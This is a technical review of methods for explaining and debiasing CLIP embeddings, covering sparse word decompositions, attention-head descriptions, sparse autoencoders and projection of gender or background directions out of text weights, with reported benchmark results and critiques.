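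A researcher can edit a concept by setting its weight to zero and rebuilding the embedding. Bhalla and colleagues did this with "glasses" and "eyewear" on CelebA. Zero-shot accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy on gender fell only from 97% to 96%. For linear classifiers trained on the word weights, the same edit lowered accuracy on glasses from 88% to 59% and on gender from 89% to 85%. If half the test faces wore glasses, guessing would score 50%, so the remaining words probably still contained some information about glasses.

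Removing a word has a different effect before the fit than after it. In the three-word example, setting the weight of "dog" to zero after the fit leaves only "snow". If "dog" is removed from the vocabulary before the fit, "puppy" replaces it and most of the concept remains.

A similar edit reduced a classifier's reliance on a spurious correlation between bird type and background. Bhalla and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the word weights of Waterbirds images and removed the influence of "bamboo", "forest", "hiking", "rainforest" and phrases that contain "forest". Accuracy on waterbirds on land rose from 48% to 60%, and accuracy on landbirds on land fell from 98% to 97%. Someone had to choose the words. The remaining 40% error rate on waterbirds on land, the rare group, suggests that the background still had much of its influence.

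### Other methods with fixed vocabularies

One way to handle missing words is to use a much larger vocabulary. *Zero-shot Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) collects about five million phrases from image captions. For each image, it retrieves the most similar phrases and fits sparse weights to only those phrases. In the comparison by *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, this method scored 46.2% on ImageNet and 18.9% on bird species, better than SpLiCE but far below CLIP on the birds.

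That study's own method, EZPC, learns one matrix for all images instead of fitting each image separately. The matrix $A$ starts with word embeddings as its columns $a_j$, and training tries to keep them close to the words while preserving CLIP's predictions. The score of image $x$ for a class with text embedding $t$ becomes a sum over concepts:

$$\sum_j (x\cdot a_j)(t\cdot a_j) = x^\top A A^\top t.$$

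EZPC scored 48.1% on ImageNet and 46.5% on bird species, close to CLIP. However, any matrix with $AA^\top$ equal to the identity would reproduce CLIP's scores exactly, whatever its columns meant. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence for the explanations. Consistent with this, giving more weight to CLIP's predictions during EZPC's training raised accuracy but introduced concepts unrelated to the image.

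Peirone and colleagues likewise object to fitting each image separately, and propose GRACE. A small network takes the similarity scores between an image and every word, and lowers the scores of irrelevant words. Training preserves the similarities between images and does not require an exact match with each embedding. GRACE reached 48.0% on ImageNet, about 5 points above SpLiCE and 14 below CLIP. *Advancing Interpretability of CLIP Representations with Concept Surrogate Model* replaces each image embedding with a weighted sum of concepts evident in the image, and reports a user study in which people found its explanations more relevant, complete and useful. According to Peirone and colleagues, the method uses a captioning model to detect the concepts, and its training preserves CLIP's similarities between images and texts.

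Peirone and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence that SpLiCE's weights are useful. They used the weights to predict human similarity ratings for 610 pairs of videos. The average rank correlation with the ratings was 0.51, compared with 0.52 for a baseline using the original embeddings and 0.56 for GRACE's weights. SpLiCE's rebuilt embeddings did worse, at 0.45, so the weights can be more useful than the embedding rebuilt from them.

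### Words before and after prompt learning

The same decomposition works on text embeddings, where the modality gap is not a problem. *What Does Prompt Learning Change?* (Kamiya, Kera and Kawamoto, 2026) used it to study learned prompts. A method called CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors trained to improve classification. The resulting prompts work well but need not correspond to any readable sentence.

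Kamiya and colleagues trained CoOp on 11 image datasets with 16 images per class, using a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder. They used the same 10,000 words to decompose each class's text embedding before and after training. On average, 1.6 of the ten strongest words stayed in the top ten, while 6.8 fell below rank 100. The change was largest on EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where an average of 0.3 words stayed in the top ten, and smallest on a set of pet breed images, where 3.1 stayed.

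Some of the new words are baffling. For EuroSAT's "Annual Crop Land" class, "farmland" and "crops" dropped below rank 100, while "defend" and "baseman" entered the top ten. For a Fiat convertible, "fiat" and "convertible" stayed near the top, but "typewriter" moved up.

These lists may not show what CoOp learned, because the fit itself may be unstable. Kamiya and colleagues warn that correlated words, such as "dog" and "puppy", can replace one another in the solution. They used a small penalty of $\lambda = 0.01$, which left about 450 nonzero weights per learned prompt. Together, these words rebuilt the embedding with a cosine of 0.98, but they did not measure how much of it the top ten words account for. A useful control would be to move the original embeddings by random vectors of the same size as CoOp's changes and count how many top words remain in the lists.

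Datasets with larger changes in their word weights tended to have larger gains in accuracy, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation is based on 11 data points, and EuroSAT, which gained 60.3 percentage points, could account for much of it.

To explain why some words change more than others, Kamiya and colleagues calculated how the classification loss would respond to a small change in one weight. For word $j$ in the prompt of class $i$, the derivative is proportional to

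$$(p_i - y_i)\,\big[x\cdot c_j - (x\cdot t_i)(t_i\cdot c_j)\big],$$

where $x$ is the image embedding, $t_i$ is the rebuilt prompt embedding and $p_i$ is the probability of class $i$. The number $y_i$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 otherwise. The bracket measures how well the image matches the part of the word that is at right angles to the current prompt. A word almost parallel to the prompt has little effect, because adding more of it mainly lengthens the vector, and rescaling removes the extra length. This could explain why training does not strengthen "farmland" in a prompt that is already about crop land.

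But CoOp adjusts the prompt's input vectors rather than these weights, which the researchers fit afterwards. They did not test whether the formula predicts which words rise, or whether removing "baseman" from the learned embedding would reduce accuracy. "Baseman" may therefore be only the nearest available label for a direction that the vocabulary has no word for.

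## Describing attention heads and learned features in words

A description drawn from a fixed vocabulary can use only the words in that vocabulary, which may be why "baseman" appeared in a prompt about satellite images. Other methods first find the parts of an embedding, then look for words to describe them. These parts can be the outputs of components inside the image encoder or directions learned from a large set of embeddings.

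### An embedding as a sum of head outputs

Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took apart CLIP's Vision Transformer. This network keeps a running vector for each image patch, plus an extra one that becomes the embedding. Attention layers move information between these vectors, using several attention heads that work in parallel. MLP layers process each vector separately. Every layer adds its output to the running vector, so the final vector is the sum of everything added along the way. The map into the joint space is linear, which gives

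$$x = \sum_{l,h} c_{l,h} + r.$$

Here $x$ is the image embedding before rescaling to length 1, $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $r$ is the combined contribution of the MLP layers and the starting vector. Each $c_{l,h}$ is a sum over image patches. All these vectors lie in the joint space, so the dot product of $c_{l,h}$ with a text embedding is that head's contribution to the image's score for the text.

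Gandelsman and colleagues tested which pieces matter by replacing them with their averages over ImageNet, a procedure called mean ablation. Replacing all the MLP contributions lowered zero-shot accuracy by only 1 to 3 points in three OpenCLIP models. Replacing the direct contributions of the attention layers before the last four also made little difference. These early layers are still essential because later heads use their output, and the ablation removes only what a layer adds directly to the final vector.

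Grouping the pieces by patch instead of by head produces a heatmap of the regions that raise an image's score for a text. When used to separate objects from their backgrounds, these heatmaps classified 75% of pixels correctly, compared with 70% for the best of six earlier methods.

### How TextSpan describes a head

TextSpan is Gandelsman and colleagues' algorithm for finding sentences that describe a head. It works as follows:

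1. Collect the head's contributions to the embeddings of many images.
2. Embed a large pool of candidate sentences. The main pool had 3,498, written by ChatGPT.
3. For each sentence, compute its dot product with every contribution, and choose the sentence whose dot products vary most across images.
4. Remove the component along the chosen sentence from all the contributions and all the other sentences.
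5. Repeat from step 3 until there are enough sentences.

Suppose a head's contributions to four images are $(2, 0)$, $(-2, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, and the candidates are "red" at $(1, 0)$, "crimson" at $(0.8, 0.6)$ and "round" at $(0, 1)$. The variances of the contributions along these directions are 2, 1.46 and 0.5, so TextSpan picks "red" first. Removing the first coordinate (step 4) cuts the variance for "crimson" to 0.18, so TextSpan picks "round" next. Without that step, it would have picked "crimson", a near-synonym of "red".

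In ViT-L, the middle-sized of the three OpenCLIP models, the last four attention layers have 64 heads. Some of them have a clear theme:

| Theme | Examples of TextSpan's descriptions |
|---|---|
| Colour | "A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph" |
| Shape | "A semicircular arch", "An isosceles triangle" |
| Place | "Photo captured in the Arizona desert", "Picture taken in Cyprus" |
| Number | "Image with six subjects", "The number fifteen" |
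| Unclear | "thrilling motorsport race", "Urban street fashion" |

Readers can check these descriptions against the heatmaps. For one place head, the patches that contributed most to "Photo taken in Paris, France" showed the Eiffel Tower.

A person has to decide what the sentences describing a head have in common, and many heads have no obvious theme. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) instead used ChatGPT to label the heads, with five hand-labelled heads as examples, and reports that heads are less entangled in larger models. *Pruning the Paradox* (2025) scores each head by how consistent its top five descriptions are. A head labelled "Professions" scored at most 1 out of 5 because its descriptions include pizzerias and a motor race.

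### Removing heads that describe places

If a head's descriptions are mostly about places, removing it should make a bird classifier depend less on the background. Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the heads they had labelled as describing locations and ran zero-shot classification on Waterbirds. For comparison, they removed ten random heads and kept the best of five attempts. The last two columns of the table, calculated from their results for each group, show how many points lower accuracy is on the unusual background than on the usual one.

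| Model | Worst group, original (%) | Worst group, random heads removed (%) | Worst group, location heads removed (%) | Background effect on waterbirds, before → after | Background effect on landbirds, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6 | 52.3 | 57.5 | 22.6 → −1.1 | 50.5 → 36.8 |
| ViT-L | 47.7 | 57.7 | 72.9 | 26.9 → 14.3 | 47.1 → 22.0 |
| ViT-H | 37.2 | 37.0 | 43.3 | 32.6 → 19.0 | 25.4 → 10.1 |

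The labels were useful, because removing location heads beat the best random removal in all three models. In ViT-L, however, about half of the background's effect remained. In ViT-H, worst-group accuracy understates the edit's success. The background effect fell considerably, but the model misclassified many waterbirds as landbirds even over water, an error that removing location heads does not correct.

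Better accuracy after removing a head is only weak evidence that the head's label is correct, since even a random removal raised accuracy by 10 points in ViT-L. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed the 144 heads of a smaller CLIP model one at a time, and the best removal raised average retrieval recall by 1.2%. Removing all the individually harmful heads together improved recall further. Some heads apparently hurt performance for reasons unrelated to any named bias.

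*Debiasing CLIP* (Yeo, Mao and colleagues, 2025) repeated the removal of location heads and found a smaller gain for ViT-L on Waterbirds, where worst-group accuracy rose from 44.5% to 61.8%. On the harder part of CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs grouped by background, removing the heads lowered accuracy in all three models by 1 to 4 points. This may be because heads that describe places also contribute information about animals, or because the place itself is a useful clue.

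Yeo and colleagues located heads without using sentences to describe them. Using images of birds on unusual backgrounds, they compared the heads that mattered most when CLIP was wrong with those that mattered most when it was right. They found heads that seem to link the background to a type of bird. Removing these heads reduced CLIP's ability to recognise the background much less than removing the heads for the background itself. TextSpan's descriptions don't distinguish between the two kinds of head, so someone who relies on them to edit CLIP may remove its knowledge of the background when only the link needs to be removed.

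Yeo and colleagues' automatic method and hand-labelling probably identified the same heads for gender in two of three models, since removing either set reduced gender imbalance in searches of FairFace by exactly the same amount.

### Features learned from embeddings

A sparse autoencoder can learn its own dictionary of features from final embeddings, without access to the encoder's heads. Each feature has a vector in the joint space, so a researcher can name it by finding the words with the most similar embeddings. The researcher can also inspect the images and texts that activate the feature most. The images may suggest a different name from the texts, particularly if the feature responds mainly to one type of input.

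Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, measure this with the modality dominance score. If $z_i$ and $z_i'$ are a feature's activations for image $i$ and its caption, the score over $M$ pairs is

$$R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\frac{|z_i|}{|z_i|+|z_i'|}.$$

A feature that is always three times as strong for images as for captions scores 0.75. Features that score more than one standard deviation above the average count as image-dominant, those more than one standard deviation below it count as text-dominant, and the rest count as cross-modal.

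Yan and colleagues first applied the score to CLIP's raw coordinates. The captions that most activated one text-dominant coordinate were about affectionate couples, but most of the images contained a lot of red. Naming the coordinate "affection" would therefore mislead readers about the images, though it would suit the captions.

Their numerical test of the categories is less convincing. Deleting 426 image-dominant coordinates out of 1,024 lowered image classification accuracy from 77.6% to 75.0%, while deleting 426 random coordinates lowered it to 75.7%. Text classification accuracy was 68.3% after deleting the text-dominant coordinates and 69.3% after deleting equally many random ones. They also call cross-modal coordinates the majority, but their results table lists only 44.

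Yan and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image and text embeddings, with 32 active features per input. For each feature, they embedded the 20 images or texts that activated it most and compared their similarity to one another with that of random examples. The autoencoder's features were more coherent than CLIP's raw coordinates on this measure. This makes the features easier to name, but the team did not ask people to check their meanings.

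### Testing for preferred directions

Even random noise yields directions, and people can usually find words to describe them. Zhao and colleagues therefore developed a statistical test of whether a set of embeddings has preferred directions. They first find the main directions of variation and rescale them to have equal spread, so that noise looks the same from every angle. If most images contain little of a concept and a few contain a lot, the points instead form streaks.

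One of their two statistics comes from Varimax, a standard method for rotating axes so that each point has a few large coordinates and many near zero. If $u_{il}$ is the coordinate of image $i$ on axis $l$, Varimax looks for the rotation that maximizes

$$V = \sum_l\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_{il}^4 - \Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_{il}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

For four points at $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$, $V$ is 0.5. Rotating the axes by 45° makes every squared coordinate 0.5 and reduces $V$ to 0, so Varimax keeps the original axes.

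For a baseline, the test rotates each image's point by its own random angle, which preserves its distance from the origin but destroys any shared direction. Many points spread evenly around a circle would have a $V$ of about 0.25 for any choice of axes. The measured $V$ for ImageNet embeddings was far outside the range from random rotations, while the value for pictures of pure noise was typical of that range ($p = 0.81$).

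This is good evidence that CLIP embeddings of real photographs have preferred directions. However, the test produces one result for the whole set, so it cannot confirm that a particular direction is a concept or that its name is right.

Zhao and colleagues use the axes from the best rotation as their concepts and name each concept with the sentences that score highest along it. For one concept, the top images showed butterflies feeding, and the sentences described the same thing. For another, the top images showed screws, but the sentences mentioned drumsticks, bassoon reeds, pencils and screwdrivers. This direction may represent long, thin objects, which no single sentence in the pool described.

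### A learned matrix for zero-shot scores

EZPC, the method in *Explaining CLIP Zero-shot Predictions Through Concepts*, starts with names and then adjusts the directions. Its class scores are sums with one term for each column of the learned matrix $A$. The columns start as CLIP's embeddings of up to several thousand phrases written by GPT-3, such as "has feathers". Training minimizes

$$L = \frac{1}{dm}\|A-\Phi\|^2 + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\text{KL}\big(p_i^{A}\,\big\|\,p_i^{\text{CLIP}}\big),$$

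where $\Phi$ holds the $m$ original phrase embeddings, each with $d$ coordinates. The first term keeps the columns close to their phrases. The second, averaged over a batch of $B$ images, penalizes differences between EZPC's class probabilities and CLIP's.

The original phrases do not work as they stand. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, they scored 1.3% on the 80 classes used for training and 0% on the other 20. They probably assigned every image to the same training class, which would score 1.25% and 0%. The phrase embeddings share a large component, and adding thousands of terms that contain it would favour the class closest to it.

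Training fixes the scores by moving the columns away from their phrases. Afterwards, a column was on average no more similar to its own phrase than two different phrases had been to each other, so the names are less reliable than the high accuracy suggests. Many explanations are sensible, such as a red crest for the cardinal, but the cardinal's list also includes "a pack of dholes" (wild dogs). A concept can also rank highly because it fits the class rather than the picture, as when "a hammock" appears for photographs of the sea that contain no hammock.

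### Reconstruction

TextSpan loses little accuracy if it describes each head with enough sentences. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced each late head's contribution in ViT-L with its projection onto 60 sentences, and everything else with averages, ImageNet accuracy was 72.8%, compared with 75.3% for the full model. Sentences from ChatGPT did better than common words or random vectors. But describing all 64 heads this way takes 3,840 sentences, far more than the roughly 20 words SpLiCE uses for an image.

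Zhao and colleagues' concepts reconstruct embeddings more closely than SpLiCE does with a similar number of concepts. This advantage does not depend on the concepts' names. Varimax rotates the concepts without changing the space they span, so they reconstruct embeddings exactly as well before the rotation as after it. The aligned sparse autoencoders also fit well, recovering most of the variance with 20 features per embedding.

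EZPC reproduces CLIP's scores rather than its embeddings. It predicted the same class as CLIP for 93% of images in the 100-class subset, but only 72% in full ImageNet. With 250 concepts instead of 4,751, agreement on the subset fell to 69%.

### Stability across runs

SpLiCE and TextSpan don't use a random starting point, so the same inputs always give the same words. Changing the vocabulary or the pool of sentences can still change the description.

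The random weights a sparse autoencoder starts from affect which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of features recurred when they retrained a large autoencoder on a language model with a different random seed. Autoencoders that keep a fixed number of active features, like Yan and colleagues', were less stable than an older type. This instability may matter less than it seems. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report that the stable features account for most of the reconstruction, and that the unstable ones often divide the same low-dimensional subspace differently.

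*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) reports the closest test to CLIP. Li trained five autoencoders on the patch vectors in a late layer of SigLIP's image encoder and paired features that pointed in similar directions. Li removed each feature and, separately, its partner, and compared the changes in the encoder's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the first change. 41% of pairs passed, and a third of the features passed with their partners in all four other autoencoders. No pair passed when the second autoencoder had random directions.

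Each autoencoder was trained on only 4,000 images, so more data might improve stability. Li also cites Papadimitriou and colleagues, who found that the most active features of autoencoders trained on SigLIP's embeddings had stable directions. But two features can point in the same direction yet respond to different parts of an image. Li wanted to check whether matching features also keep the same name, but too few of them could be named with the available object labels.

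Zhao and colleagues support the stability of their concepts with a theorem that Varimax recovers the true concepts, apart from their order and signs, if the amounts of different concepts are independent and heavy-tailed. Real concepts such as snow and skis are not independent, and the researchers did not compare the concepts from separate samples of images. The EZPC paper reports accuracy over repeated runs but not whether the explanations stayed the same.

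### Interventions

Zhao and colleagues used names to decide which concepts to remove. On Waterbirds, they looked for concepts whose top sentences agreed on the background but not on the bird, and rebuilt the image embeddings without them. Worst-group accuracy rose from 38.1% to 60.7%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 concepts gave only 39.0%, so the gain came from the removal. They did not test removing concepts at random, though random removal had helped in the experiment with heads. On CelebA, removing concepts related to eyeglasses raised worst-group accuracy only from 74.9% to 75.1%.

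Yan and colleagues found that removing image-dominant autoencoder features from photographs of people changed accuracy at recognising gender by 18 points for women and 6 for men. Removing text-dominant features from captions changed it by 7 points for women and 29 for men. They conclude that images convey more of what CLIP associates with women, and text more of what it associates with men. A shift in the classifier's threshold could produce the same pattern, because such a shift makes one gender harder to recognise and the other easier.

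SpLiCE has a more specific test in its favour, since deleting its words for glasses lowered accuracy on glasses far more than on gender.

The test of EZPC subtracted the ten concepts that contributed most to each prediction. This changed the predicted class for 16.9% of images, compared with 1.4% for ten random concepts. Some difference is inevitable, since removing the largest terms from a sum must lower it. The test also edits EZPC's score rather than CLIP's. The predicted class stayed the same for the other 83% of images, so the concepts left off a top-ten list are usually enough to produce the same prediction.

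## Projecting an attribute out of a zero-shot classifier's text weights

Removing location heads or named features changes the image embeddings. Editing a zero-shot classifier's text weights instead takes far less work. It requires one matrix, computed from a handful of prompts, and no images or labels. The method comes from earlier work on word embeddings.

### Gender in word embeddings

Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, studied 300-dimensional word vectors trained on Google News. They subtracted one vector from the other in each of ten pairs, such as "she" and "he" or "mother" and "father", and looked for the direction $g$ along which the ten differences varied most. This single direction explained most of the variation, far more than the top direction would for ten random vectors.

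Direct bias is the average absolute cosine between $g$ and words that should be neutral. For 327 occupations it was 0.08, compared with about 0.05 expected for random directions. The occupations' positions between "she" and "he" still had a rank correlation of 0.51 with crowd workers' ratings of how stereotyped each job is.

Bolukbasi and colleagues neutralised a word vector by deleting its component along the gender direction $g$ and rescaling the rest to length 1. They left out words such as "queen" and "father", because gender is part of their meaning. Neutralising also changes similarities between neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", and deleting the component along $g$ from both vectors removed 67% of the similarity between "receptionist" and "softball".

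A single direction does not capture everything about an attribute, however. *Biased Embeddings from Wild Data* (Sutton, Lansdall-Welfare and Cristianini, 2018) removed the difference between "himself" and "herself" from another set of word vectors. Before the removal, male names were closer to words about work, and female names were closer to words about family. Removing the difference reduced this gap by 37.5% for a short list of names and by 66% for a longer one.

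### Bias in the class weights

Chuang and colleagues, whose zero-shot results for Waterbirds and CelebA appeared earlier, brought the method to CLIP. They first measured the cosine between each class weight and prompts that describe the spurious attribute:

| Class | First attribute | Second attribute |
|---|---|---|
| Dark hair | male: 0.83 | female: 0.78 |
| Blond hair | male: 0.77 | female: 0.85 |
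| Landbird | land: 0.75 | water: 0.66 |
| Waterbird | land: 0.65 | water: 0.70 |

All the cosines are high because all text embeddings share a large component. The useful quantity is a difference of differences. A two-class decision depends on "blond" minus "dark", and the dot product of that vector with "female" minus "male" is

$$(0.85 - 0.77) - (0.78 - 0.83) = 0.13.$$

The corresponding figure for birds and backgrounds is 0.14. Without bias, both figures would be zero. A positive value does not prove that gender changes any predictions, because that also requires the image embeddings to vary along the same direction.

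### Deleting the attribute prompts

Let $A$ be a matrix whose columns are the embeddings of the attribute prompts. For CelebA, Chuang and colleagues used six, including "A photo of a man." and "A photo of a female celebrity." For Waterbirds, they used eight prompts about land, water, forests, oceans and similar places.

The part of a text embedding $z$ that these prompts can reproduce is the weighted sum $Ac$ closest to $z$. At the closest point, the remainder $z - Ac$ is at right angles to every column, so $A^\top(z - Ac) = 0$ and $c = (A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top z$. Subtracting $Ac$ from $z$ is the same as multiplying $z$ by

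$$P_0 = I - A(A^\top A)^{-1}A^\top.$$

The columns of $A$ are whole prompts, not text contrasts, so $P_0$ also deletes whatever the prompts have in common. In the toy space with the doctors, suppose "a woman" is $(0, -0.5, -1)$, the mirror image of "a man". The choice of columns then makes a large difference to the prompt "doctor":

| Columns of $A$ | "doctor" after projection | Score, image of the woman | Score, image of the man |
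|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.2, −1) | −0.28 | −0.12 |
| "male doctor" minus "female doctor" | (1, 0, −1) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| "a man" and "a woman" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| "male doctor" and "female doctor" | (0, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

Every choice makes the two scores equal, but the last one also deletes the doctor concept. Chuang and colleagues avoided that extreme by leaving the class names out of $A$. Even so, the cosines above imply that $P_0$ deletes at least 69% of the squared length of the dark-hair weight, since $0.83^2 = 0.69$, and at least 49% of that of the waterbird weight.

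Much of this loss is harmless in a two-class classifier, because any component the two weights share equally, such as "photo of a person", cancels in their difference. The loss is harmful when the removed content differs between the classes. For example, "waterbird" and "water background" both involve water, so the projection cannot separate a bird's habitat from the scenery in one picture.

The projection can also remove too little, because eight prompts don't fully describe the backgrounds in a photo collection. Chuang and colleagues give this as a reason for the method's weak results.

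### Why the images can stay as they are

Editing only the text may look like half a solution, because the images still contain the attribute. For the dot-product score, it is enough. An orthogonal projection has a symmetric matrix, $P^\top = P$, so

$$(Pz)\cdot x = z^\top P^\top x = z^\top P x = z\cdot(Px).$$

Projecting a direction out of the text weights gives every image the same score as projecting it out of the image embedding. Projecting it out of both also gives that score, since $(Pz)\cdot(Px) = z\cdot(P^2x)$ and projecting twice is the same as projecting once.

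Rescaling a projected text weight multiplies all its scores by a constant, so the scores still don't depend on the deleted direction, though the balance between classes can shift. Rescaling projected images multiplies each image's scores by a different constant, which can change the order of images in a search but not the predicted class of any one image.

In the toy space, both doctors score −0.2 after the text contrast is deleted from "doctor". Their image embeddings still have gender coordinates of −0.4 and 0.4, so comparing them with "a man" distinguishes them as easily as before.

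Projection removes only the text contrast, which is the direction defined by the prompts. Suppose the difference between the average image embeddings of men and women has a cosine of 0.5 with this contrast. Removing the contrast leaves $\sqrt{1 - 0.5^2}$, or 87%, of the length of that difference. Gender still affects the score if a class weight has a component along the remainder.

### Calibration with matched pairs

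Chuang and colleagues' remedy for badly chosen directions uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". After a good projection, the two should be nearly the same. They therefore look for a matrix $P$ that stays close to $P_0$ but shrinks the difference between the members of each pair. If the columns of $Z$ are the differences for all pairs in a set $S$, the problem is

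$$\min_P\ \|P - P_0\|^2 + \lambda'\|PZ\|^2, \qquad \lambda' = \frac{\lambda}{|S|}.$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $P - P_0 + \lambda' PZZ^\top = 0$, and hence

$$P^* = P_0\,(I + \lambda' ZZ^\top)^{-1}.$$

To see what the second factor does, take a direction $u$ with $ZZ^\top u = \sigma^2 u$, where $\sigma$ is large if the pairs differ strongly along $u$. Multiplying $u$ by $I + \lambda' ZZ^\top$ stretches it by $1 + \lambda'\sigma^2$, so the inverse shrinks it to

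$$\frac{1}{1 + \lambda'\sigma^2}$$

of its length. If $\lambda'\sigma^2 = 9$, a tenth remains. Directions at right angles to all the differences keep their full length. In the toy space, with one pair and no initial projection, this shrinks the gender coordinate of "doctor" from 0.2 to 0.02, and the images score −0.208 and −0.192.

In the classification experiments $\lambda$ was 1,000, which nearly deletes any direction that all pairs share. If the differences are parallel and have length 0.5, then $\lambda'\sigma^2 = 1000 \times 0.25 = 250$, and 0.4% of the component along that direction remains. At $\lambda = 200$, 2% would remain. This fits Chuang and colleagues' finding that the value of $\lambda$ hardly matters. Between 200 and 1,000, worst-group accuracy with the ResNet-50 model rose only from 71.8 to 74.0% on Waterbirds and from 80.7 to 82.2% on CelebA.

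Calibration helps only where the pairs vary in directions that $A$ lacks. If the difference within every pair is a weighted sum of the prompts in $A$, then $P_0$ already removes it and $P^* = P_0$. That may be why the pairs need class names. Pairs without them gave a worst-group accuracy of 57.5% on Waterbirds and 52.8% on CelebA, where unedited CLIP reaches 75.9%.

The same matrix also gives a vector close to the original prompt that is about equally similar to both members of every pair. Bolukbasi and colleagues' equalising step had a similar aim, but it moved the gendered words until they were equally far from each neutral word. Chuang and colleagues move the class prompt instead, because that is the vector the classifier uses.

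### Results on Waterbirds and CelebA

The table gives worst-group accuracy, with average accuracy in brackets:

| Text weights | Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | Waterbirds, ViT-L/14 | CelebA, ResNet-50 | CelebA, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 39.6 (77.3) | 45.3 (84.4) | 75.9 (82.3) | 72.8 (87.6) |
| Plain projection | 48.1 (83.6) | 61.4? (86.4?) | 61.4? (86.4?) | 71.1 (87.0) |
| Calibrated projection | 74.0 (78.7) | 68.8 (84.5) | 82.2 (84.4) | 76.1 (86.2) |

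The question marks are there because the paper prints identical plain-projection figures for ViT-L/14 on Waterbirds and ResNet-50 on CelebA, including the 25.0-point gap between average and worst group. One set is probably a copying error. The Waterbirds figures are slightly more suspect, because the CelebA figures also appear in a second table of the paper.

Plain projection gave mixed results even without the doubtful cells. It helped on Waterbirds with ResNet-50 and hurt slightly on CelebA with ViT-L/14. Calibrated projection raised worst-group accuracy in all four cases, by between 3 and 34 points, and kept average accuracy within about 2 points of the original. With ResNet-50, the best method that trains on labelled images reached a worst-group accuracy of 83.7% on Waterbirds and 90.0% on CelebA, so calibration achieves a good part of the possible gain using only sentences.

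The initial projection and the calibration both matter on Waterbirds, where calibration alone performed worse. On CelebA, calibration alone did well, and two pairs of prompts were enough. Chuang and colleagues suggest that gender is easier to put into words than a background.

They also tested image search on FairFace, with queries such as "a photo of a smart person". Their measure, MaxSkew, is the logarithm of the ratio between the most over-represented group's share of the top 1,000 results and the share each group would have if all were equally represented. With the smaller ViT-B/32 model, MaxSkew for gender fell from 0.206 to 0.102, so the more common gender's share of the results fell from roughly 61% to 55%. With ViT-L/14, MaxSkew for gender barely changed, from 0.206 to 0.200, but MaxSkew for race fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

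### Later tests of the method

Other researchers have since used the method as a baseline, with less favourable results. Pang, Hoang and Zhou (2024), in *Cross-modality debiasing*, tested calibrated projection on the same two classification tasks. They also tried several wordings of the class prompts for unedited CLIP. The figures are worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Dataset and model | Unedited CLIP, lowest to highest over wordings | Calibrated projection |
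|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, ResNet-50 | 34.0 to 43.4 | 60.4 |
| Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 | 39.6 to 56.8 | 59.7 |
| CelebA, ResNet-50 | 49.2 to 75.6 | 24.6 |
| CelebA, ViT-B/32 | 35.6 to 75.0 | 60.8 |

Pang and colleagues also found an improvement on Waterbirds, though a smaller one than Chuang and colleagues reported. On CelebA, their result for ResNet-50 was 58 points below the original result for the same model, possibly because the class prompts were worded differently. Chuang and colleagues contrasted blond hair with dark hair, while Pang and colleagues contrasted "blond" with "not blond", and CLIP handles "not" badly.

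Prompt wording can easily matter more than projection. Using unedited CLIP ViT-L/14 on CelebA, Pang and colleagues got a worst-group accuracy of 28.8% with "a photo of blond" and its negation, and 77.9% with "photo of a blond people" and its negation. The difference is 49 points, while calibration added 3 points in the original experiment. A fair test of any edit to text weights therefore has to compare it with the best unedited prompts, not just one template.

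Lian, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees*, ran both versions on ViT-L/14. For classification, they measured F1 and the largest difference between groups in the share of a class recognised correctly, averaged over classes. The groups were combinations of gender and age on CelebA, and gender alone on FACET, a set of photographs of people. For search, they recorded how often the right image ranked in the top five, and MaxSkew relative to each collection's own mix of people. All figures are multiplied by 100:

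| Test | Unedited | Plain projection | Calibrated projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, F1 | 54.0 | 49.3 | 50.1 |
| CelebA, group difference | 25.1 | 26.0 | 26.1 |
| FACET, F1 | 70.8 | 68.6 | 69.3 |
| FACET, group difference | 8.9 | 9.0 | 9.2 |
| COCO, right image in top five | 83.8 | 74.5 | 75.2 |
| COCO, MaxSkew | 13.4 | 13.6 | 13.8 |
| Flickr30K, right image in top five | 91.0 | 84.4 | 85.3 |
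| Flickr30K, MaxSkew | 20.3 | 14.1 | 14.3 |

Only the skew on Flickr30K improved clearly. On CelebA, a second measure of group differences, which averages over pairs of groups and takes the worst class, fell from 45.0 to about 42. Accuracy dropped everywhere, and calibration recovered little of the loss.

Lian and colleagues attribute the problem to using whole prompts in $A$. As they describe the method, it removes the span of prompts such as "a photo of a female doctor" and "a photo of a male doctor", which also contains the concept of a doctor. The bottom row of the toy table shows this case. Chuang and colleagues' prompts for $A$ in classification did not name the classes, so if the retest followed Lian and colleagues' description, it used a harsher version of the method than the original.

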